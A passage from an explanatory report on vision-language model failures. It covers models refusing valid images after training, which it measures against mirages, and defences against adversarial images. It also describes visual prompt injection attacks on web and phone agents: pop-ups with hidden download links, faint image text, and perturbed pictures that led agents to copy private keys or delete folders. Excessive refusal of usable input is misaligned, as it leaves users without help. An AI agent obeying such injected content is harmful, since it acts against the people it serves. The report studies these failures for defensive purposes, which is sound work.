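A wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray, is harder to catch than a missing one. Miah and colleagues had the models classify each image as related, unrelated or blank before releasing an answer. This reduced Claude Opus 4.8's mirages from 57.3 to 11.5 percent of all trials and GPT-5.4's from 72.6 to 17.7 percent, but Gemma3-4B's only from 73.9 to 60.7 percent. A separate check with a CLIP encoder, which compares the image with the question, took less than a fifth of a second and let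 through about one in ten unsuitable images. On one set of chest X-rays, however, it did no better than chance at telling the right patient's image from another patient's. A hospital should therefore match patient numbers in the file records instead of relying on the image.

### The cost of refusing usable images

Developers can also train a model to withhold an answer. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten open models on questions paired with the right image, a blank image or one of two kinds of wrong image, and taught them to answer only when the image was right. The mirage rate on unsuitable images fell from 45–88 percent to 3–18 percent. But when they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on valid images alone, its mirage rate rose from 45 to 96 percent. A company that trains a model on its own invoices, using only questions the invoices can answer, could cause the same problem without noticing.

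The trained models also refused to answer questions about more valid images. Four versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose training differed only in the random starting point, refused for between 3.5 and 25.0 percent of valid images, compared with 2.6 percent before training. One trained version of InternVL3-8B refused for 44 percent. The versions with the fewest mirages refused the most valid images, so the mirage rate alone is a poor basis for choosing between them.

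A service can use the withholding rule to decide whether this training is worthwhile. Across the four Qwen runs, training reduced mirages from an average of 45.0 to 9.4 percent of unsuitable images and raised refusals from 2.6 to 14.8 percent of valid ones. Suppose a service receives 10,000 images, of which 100 are blank or wrong. Training would prevent about 36 mirages and add about 1,210 unnecessary refusals, or 34 for each mirage prevented. That is worthwhile if a mirage does more than 34 times as much harm as an unnecessary refusal. If only 10 of the 10,000 images are unsuitable, the ratio rises to about 340. A service with few unsuitable images will usually do better to screen them with simple software checks and keep a model that answers readily.

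The balance can also shift after training. Ahmed and colleagues changed how readily one trained model begins a refusal, which cut its refusals of valid images from 29 to 10 percent at a mirage rate of about 10 percent.

An unnecessary refusal can harm blind users more than others. They may be alone with the object they want to identify, and they can't look at the photo to see what went wrong. If the system says only "I can't answer this", they could take several more photos with the same fault. The harm from refusing, c, is therefore high, which lowers the threshold for answering. But blind users also can't check the answer against the picture, so they are less likely to notice an error, and L may be higher too. A tentative answer is usually better than none when the user wants to identify a tin of soup. If the question is about a dose of medicine, the system should read out what is legible,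 say which part is missing, and give an instruction the user can follow, such as moving the camera to the left. If that fails, it can offer to connect them to a person.

In medicine, the harm from withholding an answer depends on whether someone else can read the scan in time. The hospital loses little if a radiologist will read it anyway. But in a clinic with no radiologist, or when the scan shows a bleed that needs treatment within the hour, withholding an answer unnecessarily can do as much harm as giving a wrong one. A hospital could set different thresholds for urgent and routine scans, and send every scan the model doesn't answer on straight to a named person. It shouldn't treat a withheld answer as a normal result or leave the scan at the back of the queue. The sickest patients find it hardest to keep still, so their scans may be among those the model can't interpret.

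## Removing perturbations and hardening the model

Withholding an answer protects users from a doubtful image, but an operator can instead try to get the right answer despite the perturbation. Purification cleans the pixels before the model reads them, adversarial training makes the encoder less sensitive to small changes, and answer aggregation combines the model's replies to several versions of a question. Purification has the best published scores, but nearly all come from tests in which the attacker didn't know purification was in use. Purification also lowers accuracy on small print in images nobody has attacked.

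### Purification

Blurring an image weakens many perturbations but also removes real detail. Purification is meant to avoid that loss by using a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn random noise into a picture in small steps. The purifier adds noise to the image to drown out the perturbation, and the diffusion model then removes the noise. The result should be a natural-looking picture close to the original.

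Too little noise leaves part of the perturbation in place, and too much forces the generator to invent content. DiffPure, a method from 2022, adds the same amount to every image. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, choose the amount separately for each image. Their method, DiffCAP, works as follows:

1. It adds a small dose of Gaussian noise, which is random noise that follows a bell curve.
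2. A CLIP encoder computes the embedding of the noisier image, and the software compares it with the embedding from before the dose.
3. If the cosine similarity of the two is below 0.96, where 1 means that they point in the same direction, DiffCAP adds another dose. Otherwise it stops.
4. The diffusion model removes the noise, and the vision-language model reads the result.

The idea is that an attacked image's embedding keeps shifting until the noise overwhelms the perturbation, after which adding more noise changes the embedding little. To find the threshold, Fu and colleagues added noise to 100 pairs of clean and attacked images until the two groups' similarity scores looked alike. Thresholds from 0.95 to 0.97 worked about equally well.

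In the main tests, an attack at 4/255 reduced LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on general questions about photographs from 74.5 percent to zero, and DiffCAP restored it to 68.5 percent. DiffCAP also worked against a larger budget of 16/255. Fu and colleagues tested this on captions scored by CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. LLaVA scored 115.5 on clean photographs, 1.5 on attacked ones, and 109.7 after DiffCAP purified the attacked images.

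DiffCAP takes about 1.1 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, compared with 2.3 seconds for DiffPure, and needs 2.5 gigabytes of memory. JPEG-DL, a trainable form of JPEG compression, is much faster, at a hundredth of a second. It kept the caption score at 77.2 under attacks at 4/255, but the score fell to 5.0 at 16/255. Good results at a small perturbation budget can therefore hide that a defence is nearly useless at 16/255, which transfer attacks commonly use.

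A method that protects an image classifier may fail in a vision-language model. CLIPure corrects the single vector in which CLIP summarises a picture. Under attack at 4/255, it kept CLIP's accuracy at 84.6 percent on one classification test, the best of any method in the comparison. With the same defence, LLaVA's caption score was 3.4, about the same as without it. Fu and colleagues suggest that this is because the language part of the model uses the vectors for individual patches, which CLIPure does not change.

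### Small print and faint details

A purified image can differ more from the original than the attacked one did. In a test where attacks changed each channel value by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels, DiffCAP's output had a signal-to-noise ratio of 28 to 30 decibels relative to the clean image, which corresponds to a typical error of 8 to 10 levels. DiffPure's typical error was 14 to 17 levels. The model still works despite these errors because they don't push the encoder towards any particular wrong answer.

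But the errors still matter when the answer depends on fine detail. On TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, DiffCAP lowered LLaVA's accuracy on clean images from 37.1 to 28.3 percent, and DiffPure lowered it to 20.9 percent. For captions of everyday scenes, DiffCAP slightly raised the score on clean images, from 115.5 to 120.4.

A rough calculation shows that the noise DiffCAP adds can hide a small, faint detail but leave a larger one visible. For budgets above 4/255, Fu and colleagues set a minimum amount of noise. By their formula, its standard deviation is about 18 brightness levels if pixel values run from −1 to 1, as they usually do in diffusion models. Suppose a lesion on a scan is 4 levels brighter than the tissue around it. If it covers 3 × 3 pixels, the noise in its average brightness is 18 / 3 = 6 levels, more than the difference that makes it visible. Over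 20 × 20 pixels, that noise falls to 0.9 levels, so the lesion still stands out.

When noise hides a detail, the generator fills the gap with whatever usually appears there. On a scan, this will mostly be healthy tissue. On a medicine label, the generator could remove a faint decimal point and turn 0.5 mg into 5 mg, and the purified label would look clean. The published tests used photographs, sketches and handwritten digits, so their results may not carry over to medical images.

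Purification is therefore better suited to questions about the main subject of a picture than to doses, serial numbers or diagnoses. For these details, a system should keep the original image and have the model read both it and the purified version. If the two transcriptions of a dose differ, either the perturbation or the purifier has changed the result. The system can't tell which from the images alone, so it should ask for another source.

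### Adversarial training

Adversarial training leaves the image alone and changes the encoder. During training, software repeatedly attacks the encoder and adjusts it to resist the attacks. The goal is to find the encoder parameters θ that give

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(F_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a training image, y is the correct output, F_θ is the encoder and L measures its error. The inner part finds the perturbation δ that increases the error most within the budget ε, and the outer part adjusts the encoder to reduce that error, averaged over the training images.

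Finding the worst perturbation exactly is impractical, so researchers approximate it. They take repeated small steps in the direction that raises the error and pull back any value that leaves the budget. With ten steps, a common choice, each training update takes about eleven passes through the encoder instead of one. After training, the hardened encoder is as fast as the original.

Researchers applied this method to CLIP before they trained whole vision-language models with it. TeCoA, from 2023, trained CLIP to match perturbed images with their category labels. In 2024, Schlarmann and colleagues released RobustCLIP, whose FARE method needs no labels. It trains the encoder to minimise

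‖F_θ(x + δ) − F_original(x)‖²

so that the output for a perturbed image stays close to the original encoder's output for the clean one. The hardened encoder can then replace the original in LLaVA without any retraining of the language part.

Both methods harden the encoder, but the model's descriptions lose some detail. In one example from *AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the original model described a clean photograph as "A tray with a sandwich and french fries", while the FARE version described only a table of food. *AdPO* therefore trains the encoder on whole answers, using preference optimisation, a technique that trains language models on pairs of better and worse answers. The model describes a clean image and its attacked version, producing a good description and a bad one. Training then makes the good description more probable for the clean image and the bad one less probable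 for the attacked image. A further term in the training objective makes the good description more probable for the attacked image as well.

Running a full-size language model at every training step takes a lot of compute, so Liu and colleagues used a small one with 450 million parameters. They then moved the hardened encoder into models with 7 and 9 billion parameters, where it still helped. With LLaVA, AdPO scored 109.2 on captions of clean images and 47.8 under attack at 4/255, compared with 102.4 and 40.9 for FARE.

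*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds captions to FARE's approach. The method, DAFT, keeps the encoder's output for a perturbed image close to its original output for the clean image. It also moves that output towards the embedding of the image's own caption and away from the most similar caption of another image. When Wang and colleagues used the least similar caption instead, CLIP's classification accuracy under attack at 2/255 fell from 38.9 to 0.2 percent, apparently because the task became too easy for the encoder to learn from.

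DAFT's advantage over FARE is small. Across four sets of questions, LLaVA averaged 24.5 percent under attack at 4/255 with DAFT and 23.6 percent with FARE. DAFT was better on three of the four sets and on both caption sets, so the improvement is probably real. DAFT takes about 2 percent more training time per step.

The loss on clean images was much larger than this improvement. Average accuracy on the four sets fell from 55.3 percent with the original encoder to 47.5 percent with DAFT, and accuracy on questions about text fell from 45.3 to 25.2 percent. When CLIP sorted satellite images by type of land use, its accuracy fell from 63.1 to 16.3 percent, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing among ten types. Wang and colleagues had trained the encoder on everyday photographs, so a hospital or mapping company should test a hardened encoder on its own clean images before using it.

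On VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, accuracy on clean images instead rose from 38.8 to 42.4 percent. Many of these photos are blurred or don't show what the person asked about, so "unanswerable" is often the right reply. The hardened model may have scored higher only because it gave that reply more often.

Adversarial training works much better against attackers who want one exact sentence. Liu and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce five chosen sentences, including a false medical statement and a false earthquake report, using 20 images for each sentence and 10,000 optimisation steps per image. The attack worked on all 100 images with the original encoder, on 3 with a FARE encoder hardened at 2/255, and on none with AdPO. But an attack counted as a success only if the target sentence appeared in the output, so a model that gave some other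 wrong description counted as protected.

### How the scores compare

The table shows scores for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters from tests by Fu and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues. The two groups' figures match for the undefended model and for FARE. Each cell gives the score on clean images, then the score under attack at 4/255.

| Defence | Captions (CIDEr) | General questions | Questions about text |
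|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 / 3.1 | 74.5% / 0.0% | 37.1% / 0.0% |
| FARE, hardened at 4/255 | 102.4 / 40.9 | 68.3% / 30.5% | 27.6% / 10.9% |
| AdPO, hardened at 4/255 | 109.2 / 47.8 | 70.0% / 32.4% | 30.0% / 10.1% |
| JPEG-DL | 113.3 / 77.2 | 68.8% / 45.8% | 34.6% / 21.1% |
| DiffPure | 106.5 / 105.0 | 67.3% / 66.0% | 20.9% / 22.2% |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 / 116.9 | 70.3% / 68.5% | 28.3% / 28.9% |

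The comparison favours purification more than it should. In these tests the attacker could use the model's gradients but didn't know about any processing before the model. A hardened encoder is part of the model, so the attacker optimised against the defence itself when attacking FARE and AdPO, but against an undefended model when attacking the purifiers. The scores therefore show that DiffCAP works very well against an attacker who isn't expecting it, but not that purification is stronger than adversarial training.

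Fu and colleagues also tested DiffCAP against an attacker who knew how it worked and had a budget of 8/255. The attacker ran the purifier at every optimisation step but computed the gradient as if the purifier left the image unchanged, and averaged over three runs to allow for the random noise. LLaVA's accuracy on general questions fell only from 69.9 percent on purified clean images to 66.9 percent under attack, and on questions about text from 25.1 to 21.7 percent.

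This result is encouraging but not conclusive. The test used 100 images per dataset and 50 optimisation steps. Averaging over several runs should strengthen the attack, but the averaged attack did less damage than the unaveraged one in four of the eight model-dataset combinations. Either the samples were too small to show the difference or the attack was still far from the strongest possible. A more determined attacker would compute the gradient through the denoising and average over many more runs.

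An operator also has to consider how often attacks happen, because every defence in the table lowers accuracy on clean questions. If a defence loses *a* points on clean images and gains *b* points on attacked ones, it raises average accuracy only when the share of attacked images exceeds *a* / (*a* + *b*). With the figures above, the required shares are:

| Defence | General questions | Questions about text |
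|---|---|---|
| AdPO | 12% | 41% |
| JPEG-DL | 11% | 11% |
| DiffCAP | 6% | 23% |

Few services receive that many attacked images. The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, so a service that fears a single damaging, deliberate deception may accept lower average accuracy. A service can also purify only the images that a detector flags. If the detector catches 95 percent of attacks and flags 5 percent of clean images, the share of images that must be attacked before DiffCAP improves overall accuracy on questions about text falls from 23 to about 1.6 percent. To use a hardened encoder only on flagged images, the operator must also run the original model.

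### Combining answers to several questions

A perturbation that works for one question may fail for another, especially if the attacker computed it for a particular wording. *PDA* (2026), short for paraphrase, decomposition and aggregation, tries to exploit this. A language model rewrites the user's question in several ways, then breaks each version into simple questions. The vision-language model answers these from the image, and the system combines the answers into a final one.

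For the medicine label, "How many tablets should I take a day?" might become "How many tablets are in one dose?" and "How many times a day does the label say to take a dose?" The system rewrites the question without using the image, so a perturbation can't influence the resulting questions. The method requires no training or access to the model's weights, so customers of a commercial service can use it. But five versions of a question with four simple questions each require 20 requests about the image, plus those for rewriting and combining.

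Combining answers helps only if most of them are right. If five answers are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 84 percent of the time. But if a perturbation lowers each answer's accuracy to 30 percent and pushes the wrong ones towards the same error, the vote is right only 16 percent of the time, which is worse than a single answer.

Transfer attacks are likely to produce the second situation, because the model receives the same altered visual tokens however the question is worded. Nie and colleagues show one perturbed image that made six commercial models report the same market scene, both when describing the image and when answering questions about it. VALD, the detection system that combines descriptions of cropped and blurred copies, has an advantage here because cropping or blurring the image also changes the visual tokens.

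Simple questions could still expose an attack if one of the replies reveals a trace of the original picture, such as the boat maker's logo in the sheep example. A system that withholds its answer when the replies conflict would use them better than one that takes a vote.

### Randomised smoothing

The scores so far show how defences performed against specific attacks. Randomised smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee against every perturbation up to a certain size, whatever attack produces it.

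The operator makes many copies of the image, adds different Gaussian noise to each, asks the same question about all of them and returns the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and p a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy produces this answer. Cohen and colleagues showed in 2019 that the most common answer stays the same for any change to the image that is shorter than

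R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

The length here is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all channel values, which are on a scale from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard bell curve lies. The guarantee works because the noise turns each image into a cloud of possible images. If an attacker moves the image a short distance compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so each answer's share can't change enough for another answer to win.

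With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, and R is about 0.58. Changing each of the 150,528 channel values of a 224 × 224 colour image by 16/255 produces a change of length

16/255 × √150,528 ≈ 24

which is about 42 times the guaranteed radius. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over all the values, the guarantee covers less than half a brightness level per value. It covers a change of 16 levels only if the attacker alters no more than 85 of the 150,528 values.

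More noise would increase the radius if p stayed the same. A radius of 24 with p = 0.99 would require a σ of about 10, ten times the whole range from black to white. No model could recognise anything in such an image, so p would fall sharply. Even σ = 0.25 is 64 brightness levels, enough to make most small print unreadable.

Estimating p also takes a lot of computation. Even if the model gives the same answer for every noisy copy, the operator needs about 690 copies to establish with 99.9 percent confidence that p is at least 0.99. The operator also needs a fixed set of answers, or a rule for when two differently worded answers count as the same. This is feasible when the answer is a dose between one and ten tablets, but harder when it is a description of a scene.

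The guarantee covers only the stability of the answer. A model that ignores the image and always answers "two tablets" has a p close to 1 and gets a strong guarantee, even if the label reads "four tablets". Before relying on smoothing, an operator has to check that the model still answers correctly from noisy images.

Fu and colleagues use the same mathematics to argue that enough noise will overcome an adversarial perturbation. Their theorem assumes that the classifier keeps favouring the right label at every noise level, even when the image is almost pure noise. Real classifiers don't do this, and DiffCAP adds far less noise than the guarantee would require for the attacks in their tests. The theorem helps explain the design, but the evidence that DiffCAP works comes from the experiments.

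### Misrendered images

None of these methods corrects a misrendered image. If the medicine label arrives sideways, purification cleans the image but leaves the label sideways. If software has dropped a transparency layer and revealed a hidden picture, purification preserves the hidden picture. Smoothing can guarantee that the model's answer is stable even when the model has received the wrong picture.

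A hardened encoder keeps its output steady when each pixel value changes by a few levels. Rotation, a lost layer or a swapped colour channel changes many values by far more, so the encoder's training does not prepare it for these changes. If resizing has already blurred small text, the hardened encoder's loss of fine detail may make the text even harder to read.

Purification can also hide damage that would have warned the user. When a smeared digit could be a 3 or an 8, the generator may draw a sharp 8. A user who sees the smear might take another photo, but the model receives a clear digit, and nothing in that image would lead it to express doubt. The preview should therefore show any purified image the model reads beside the original.

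In tests by Lin and colleagues, changing an image's size by one pixel could make a model answer wrongly even though its visual tokens still contained the right answer. When this rendering fault occurs, rewording the question may retrieve the answer. None of these defences is useful unless the software that prepares the image works correctly.

### Results against newer attacks

Most published tests of these defences predate the strongest transfer attacks or use easier conditions. The main tests of AdPO and DAFT use perturbation budgets of up to 4/255 on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and give the attacker the model's weights, which a transfer attacker lacks. These results are therefore not enough to predict how a hardened encoder would perform against a transfer attack at 16/255, because the larger budget makes the attack stronger while the lack of access to the weights makes it weaker.

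Fu and colleagues tested DiffCAP against AttackVLM, an old transfer attack from 2023 that tries to make a model produce a description chosen by the attacker. They used it on MiniGPT-4, an early open model, and measured how closely the answers matched the attacker's text. The average similarity was 0.42 for clean images, 0.73 for attacked ones and 0.47 after purification. When the attacker could also query the model, purification reduced the similarity from 0.76 to 0.44. AttackVLM used a single CLIP encoder as its surrogate, while O-Attack uses three.

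Nie and colleagues tested O-Attack only against more reasoning, which didn't reliably help, and not against any of these defences. DiffCAP's caption scores at 16/255 suggest that it would help, as does Kadvil and colleagues' finding that simple blurring undid much of the damage from M-Attack. But O-Attack optimises each perturbation over ten randomly changed views of the image at every step, which may help the perturbation survive further processing. A denoiser might also keep or even sharpen the faint outlines of the target scene in O-Attack's perturbations, because they don't look like noise. Both groups have published their code, so other researchers could settle the question on open models fairly easily.

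An operator who can't wait for that result and runs an open model can replace its encoder, after checking how much performance is lost on clean images of the kind the service receives. A customer of a commercial service can only purify images before sending them or ask more questions. In either case, it is sensible to start with flagged photographs where the main subject matters, such as product listings, and to keep the original file in case someone disputes the answer.

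## Limiting what an agent does because of an image

Detectors and purifiers let some altered images through, so a system has to stay safe even when the model misreads one. If the model only answers questions, the user may notice a strange answer before acting on it, but an agent acts by itself. Anthropic points out that agents in a web browser can open addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files, and that an attacker who influences the model can exploit all of these. A misread image can then lead an agent to make a payment, message the wrong person or delete a file.

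### False pictures and hidden instructions

A false picture misstates a fact. For example, an invoice for £1,824 might reach the model looking like one for £7,824. A hidden instruction is a prompt injection placed in an image, such as text telling the model to email the company's files to a stranger. The text may be too faint for a person to notice, or become legible only after software shrinks the picture, as in the attack by Trail of Bits. It can also be in plain view on a page that only the agent is looking at.

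These failures need different safeguards. A model that ignores every instruction in an image will still pay £7,824, because the user asked it to pay the invoice. Comparing the total with the purchase order would stop that payment but not the email.

Words in an image can also mislead a model without instructing it to do anything. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested image encoders on 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading words attached. Adversarially trained versions of CLIP named the object correctly 31.6 percent of the time, less often than ordinary CLIP. Training an encoder to resist small pixel changes may therefore make it easier to fool with misleading words.

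### Whose instructions count

When a manager asks an agent to pay an invoice, the agent receives the request together with the words on the invoice, which could come from anyone. The manager, unlike whoever printed the invoice, has the authority to spend the company's money. The agent should therefore treat text in an image as information about the image rather than an instruction. If the invoice asks for payment to a new account, the agent should report this to the manager, who can decide what to do.

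Developers have adopted this principle in their published rules. The *Model Spec* sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each instruction in it has "an authority level". Under the October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec*, instructions inside images, attached files and tool outputs have no authority by default. An earlier edition ranked "Untrusted Text" last, below the platform, the developer, the user and OpenAI's guidelines, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

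Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) uses "principals" for the parties whose instructions Claude should weigh: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the users. Claude should treat instructions in documents and tool results as information.

The principle is harder to apply on a web page, where an agent has to follow some of the text on the screen. If a shop asks customers to choose a delivery date before paying, the user wants the agent to choose one. By assigning the task, the user has authorized ordinary steps like this, but not sending the card number somewhere else. An attacker can exploit this by disguising a harmful request as an ordinary step.

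### Attacks on agents in controlled tests

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks of this kind on mock-ups of ten websites. The agent had a harmless task, such as finding the cheapest 55-inch television at Walmart. A pop-up then asked it to sign in, prove it was human, allow notifications or add a browser extension. Nothing in the pop-up looked harmful, but its button led to an attacker's page or started a download. The button's link address was in the page's HTML, the code that describes the page to the browser, but not in the screenshot.

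The researchers tested two agents, both running on the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B. The computer-use agent works from screenshots alone, while the browser-use agent also receives a list of the page's buttons and fields. An attack succeeded if the agent downloaded the file, typed something into the false sign-in page or granted the permission. Without any defence, attacks succeeded in 92.0 percent of runs with the computer-use agent and 89.3 percent with the browser-use agent.

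Zhang and colleagues then added defences one at a time and let the attacker adapt to each. The attacker knew how the defence worked, though not its weights, and had up to ten attempts at each page. The attacker's average success rate was about 92 percent against both agents, so the defences made almost no difference overall. The table gives success rates for five of the defences, with the computer-use agent first and the browser-use agent second.

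| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| WARD-2B, a detector | 91.5% / 87.0% | 96.1% / 92.0% |
| SnapGuard, a detector | 24.3% / 15.9% | 78.3% / 80.6% |
| DeAction, which checks each action against the task | 60.9% / 70.4% | 88.3% / 74.1% |
| A warning in the agent's prompt | 96.5% / 89.4% | 99.1% / 96.7% |
| Examples of safe behaviour in the prompt | 36.9% / 90.9% | 69.8% / 95.2% |

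SnapGuard did well against the fixed attack largely by accident, because nearly all its alarms came from a check of image complexity that the plain test pages happened to trigger. DeAction provided protection but interrupted 43 of 60 harmless runs with the browser-use agent, compared with only 5 of 60 with the computer-use agent. Training WARD on the attack pages reduced the fixed attack's success rate to zero. But the retrained detector also flagged 38.9 percent of harmless pop-ups in one setting and 76.7 percent in the other, so it had probably learned to flag pop-ups in general.

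Earlier tests had used more obvious attacks. The web pages in *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) stated the malicious task openly. Across 306 cases on five platforms, the attacks succeeded up to 51 percent of the time against computer-use agents and up to 100 percent against browser-use agents. When Zhang and colleagues ran pop-ups from that benchmark, several defences cut the success rate to nearly zero, but the same defences did little against pop-ups that looked ordinary.

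Phone agents have similar weaknesses. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection against Mobile GUI Agents via User-Generated Content* (2026) tested five agents across ten apps and found that all five were vulnerable to content that an ordinary user could post. How realistic the content looked did not predict whether the attack worked, so filtering out odd-looking posts would not be a dependable defence. The study measured only the agent's next action on a single screenshot, not any later harm.

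An attacker can also use an altered picture that contains no legible instruction. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed such pictures on web pages that agents visited during harmless tasks. The attacker had the target model's weights and could change each pixel value by about 32 levels within one region of the page. The aim was to make the agent run a damaging command, such as one that copied a private key, deleted a folder or stopped a security service.

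Across 600 runs with five open models, the model wrote the attacker's command in 84.5 percent of cases. The agent's software recognised the command as an action in 47.0 percent, and the computer's files, settings or services changed as the attacker intended in 20.3 percent. Counting only what the model wrote would overstate the number of successful attacks about fourfold. UI-TARS-1.5-7B wrote the command every time but never completed the attack, while Qwen3.5-4B completed it in 55.8 percent of runs.

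The attack depended on the picture's position on the page. The picture made the model write the command in 11 of 12 trials at its original position, but in none of 96 after the researchers moved it. This offers limited protection, because someone who controls a page also controls its layout. In one successful run, the agent copied a file into the attacker's folder and then continued the software installation its user had requested, so a user who checked only whether the installation had worked would have noticed nothing wrong.

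### Figures from developers

Developers publish their own prompt injection test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. These tests don't isolate attacks through images, because they cover prompt injection in general, and much of it arrives as text. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the figures for one widely used test, run by the security firm Gray Swan. The figures for the older Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat's account of its February 2026 system card and concern an agent that operates a graphical interface.

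| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan test | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark, Gray Swan test | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan test | 15 | 20.0% |

An agent that reads thousands of strangers' pages gives attackers many chances, so its operator should look at attack success rates for repeated attempts. These rates also depend on the setting. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts.

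Prompt injection also never succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is a strong result, though the sample is too small to rule out a true success rate of about 2 percent. The same article notes that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test, but also warns that the new model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic released a later model, Claude Fable 5.2, in November 2026.

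The gap between zero and 92 percent probably reflects differences in both the models and the tests. Zhang and colleagues attacked small open models, while Anthropic tested a much larger one that it had trained to resist such attacks. Zhang and colleagues did not test their pop-ups on any Claude or GPT model, so nobody can tell from these figures how Opus 5 would respond to an ordinary-looking request with a harmful address behind it.

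Safeguards outside the model can lower the risk further. Anthropic reports that new safeguards in its browser extension reduced an adaptive attacker's success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0 to 1.4 percent. At that rate, 14 in 1,000 such attacks would still succeed, and the damage would depend on what the agent was able to do.

### Giving the agent fewer permissions

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. An agent that compares television prices has to read web pages, but it doesn't need to download programs or access the user's passwords. A third of the pages in the study by Zhang and colleagues led straight to a download, and a browser that refused all downloads would have stopped those attacks regardless of the model's output.

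An operator can't always remove the dangerous tool. All the harmless tasks in the *AgentHijack* tests required a terminal, a window for typing commands to the computer. The operator could still have run the agent under an account that can't read private keys or stop services. Liu and colleagues recommend this kind of separation, along with requiring special approval before the agent opens a terminal, copies files, changes settings or controls services.

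Least privilege can't protect against misuse of the permissions that remain. An agent that pays invoices, for example, must be able to send money. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together, since an agent that can read private files and send email could be tricked into emailing those files to an attacker. Narrow limits reduce the possible damage. The payment tool might pay only suppliers already on file, and no more than the company owes them.

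### Separating reading from acting

A system can also deny tool access to the model that reads the image. That model fills in a form with fixed fields, ordinary software checks the form, and a separate program carries out the action without receiving the image. If a field accepts only a number, an instruction hidden in the image can change the number but can't add a command. A free-text field such as "notes" is riskier because an instruction copied into it could influence any other model that reads it, so software should keep such fields away from every model that can act.

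Microsoft uses two related methods, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*: spotlighting, which separates untrusted input from the rest of the prompt, and FIDES, which controls how information flows through the system. Systems of this kind label data by its source and block certain actions that depend on untrusted data. Unlike marking, which helps only if the model treats the marked input as untrusted, blocking works even when the model follows a malicious instruction.

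Separation does not protect against an image that shows false information. If the amount is wrong, "£7,824" is still a valid entry in the amount field, and the payment program has no basis for rejecting it. Separation is also difficult for an agent that navigates by screenshots, because each click depends on what the last image showed. For such an agent, the user or operator can decide before the task begins which websites and types of action to allow, and have software enforce those limits.

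### Checking the screen against other records

Before an agent clicks on a point in a screenshot, software can look up which page element is there and where it leads. In the attacks by Zhang and colleagues, this would have revealed the address the button linked to, and a rule allowing only addresses on the shop's own website would have blocked the click. WARD can also read a page's HTML, yet it let nearly all the attacks through, so a fixed rule seems safer here than relying on another model.

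But the structure of a page can disagree with what the page displays. A link can show one address and open another. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier attack, EIA, which collected private information through transparent elements that were in the HTML but invisible on the screen. Conversely, words inside a picture are visible on the screen but don't appear in the HTML as text. A page can also change between the screenshot and the click. If the HTML and the screenshot disagree, the agent should stop. Agreement is only weak evidence that a page is safe when an attacker controls it, because the attacker wrote both.

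The check is more useful when the attacker controls only part of an honest website. *Stealthy Visual Prompt Injection for Vulnerability Detection in Web Agents* (Dai, Ma et al., 2026) confined its altered images to areas such as advertising slots and merchants' own content. An altered advertisement can make a model misread the price beside it, but the price in the shop's database stays the same. Records that the sender of the image cannot edit, such as a company's own purchase orders, are better still. However, they can be wrong or out of date, and a record created by a model reading an earlier image may contain the same kind of error.

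### Asking the user

A request for confirmation should show what will happen if the user agrees, including any recipient, amount, full web address or command. Software should take these details from the action itself, not from the model's summary, which may repeat the misreading or omit the harmful step. The request should also show the relevant part of the image as the model received it, large enough to read.

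Showing those pixels works well against an adversarial perturbation, because the user still sees £1,824, but less well if the rendering software has substituted a different picture, because the user sees that picture too. The request should therefore include the original file, opened by separate software. Neither image would help against the pop-ups described above, which look like ordinary sign-in requests, so the user would need to see the address behind the button.

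People also stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless. If a clerk approves 50 payments a day and one a month is wrong, the clerk sees about a thousand correct payments for every mistake. It is better for an agent to ask for approval only when a check has failed or an action is expensive or hard to undo. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the model is much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse. An operator can make more actions reversible with any model, for example by moving deleted files to a recycle bin or holding payments for a day.

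### An invoice with a misread total

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers, and a furniture maker sends a photographed invoice for 40 chairs at £38 each. The chairs cost £1,520, and 20 percent tax adds £304, for a total of £1,824. A crease runs through the total, and the model reads the amount as £7,824.

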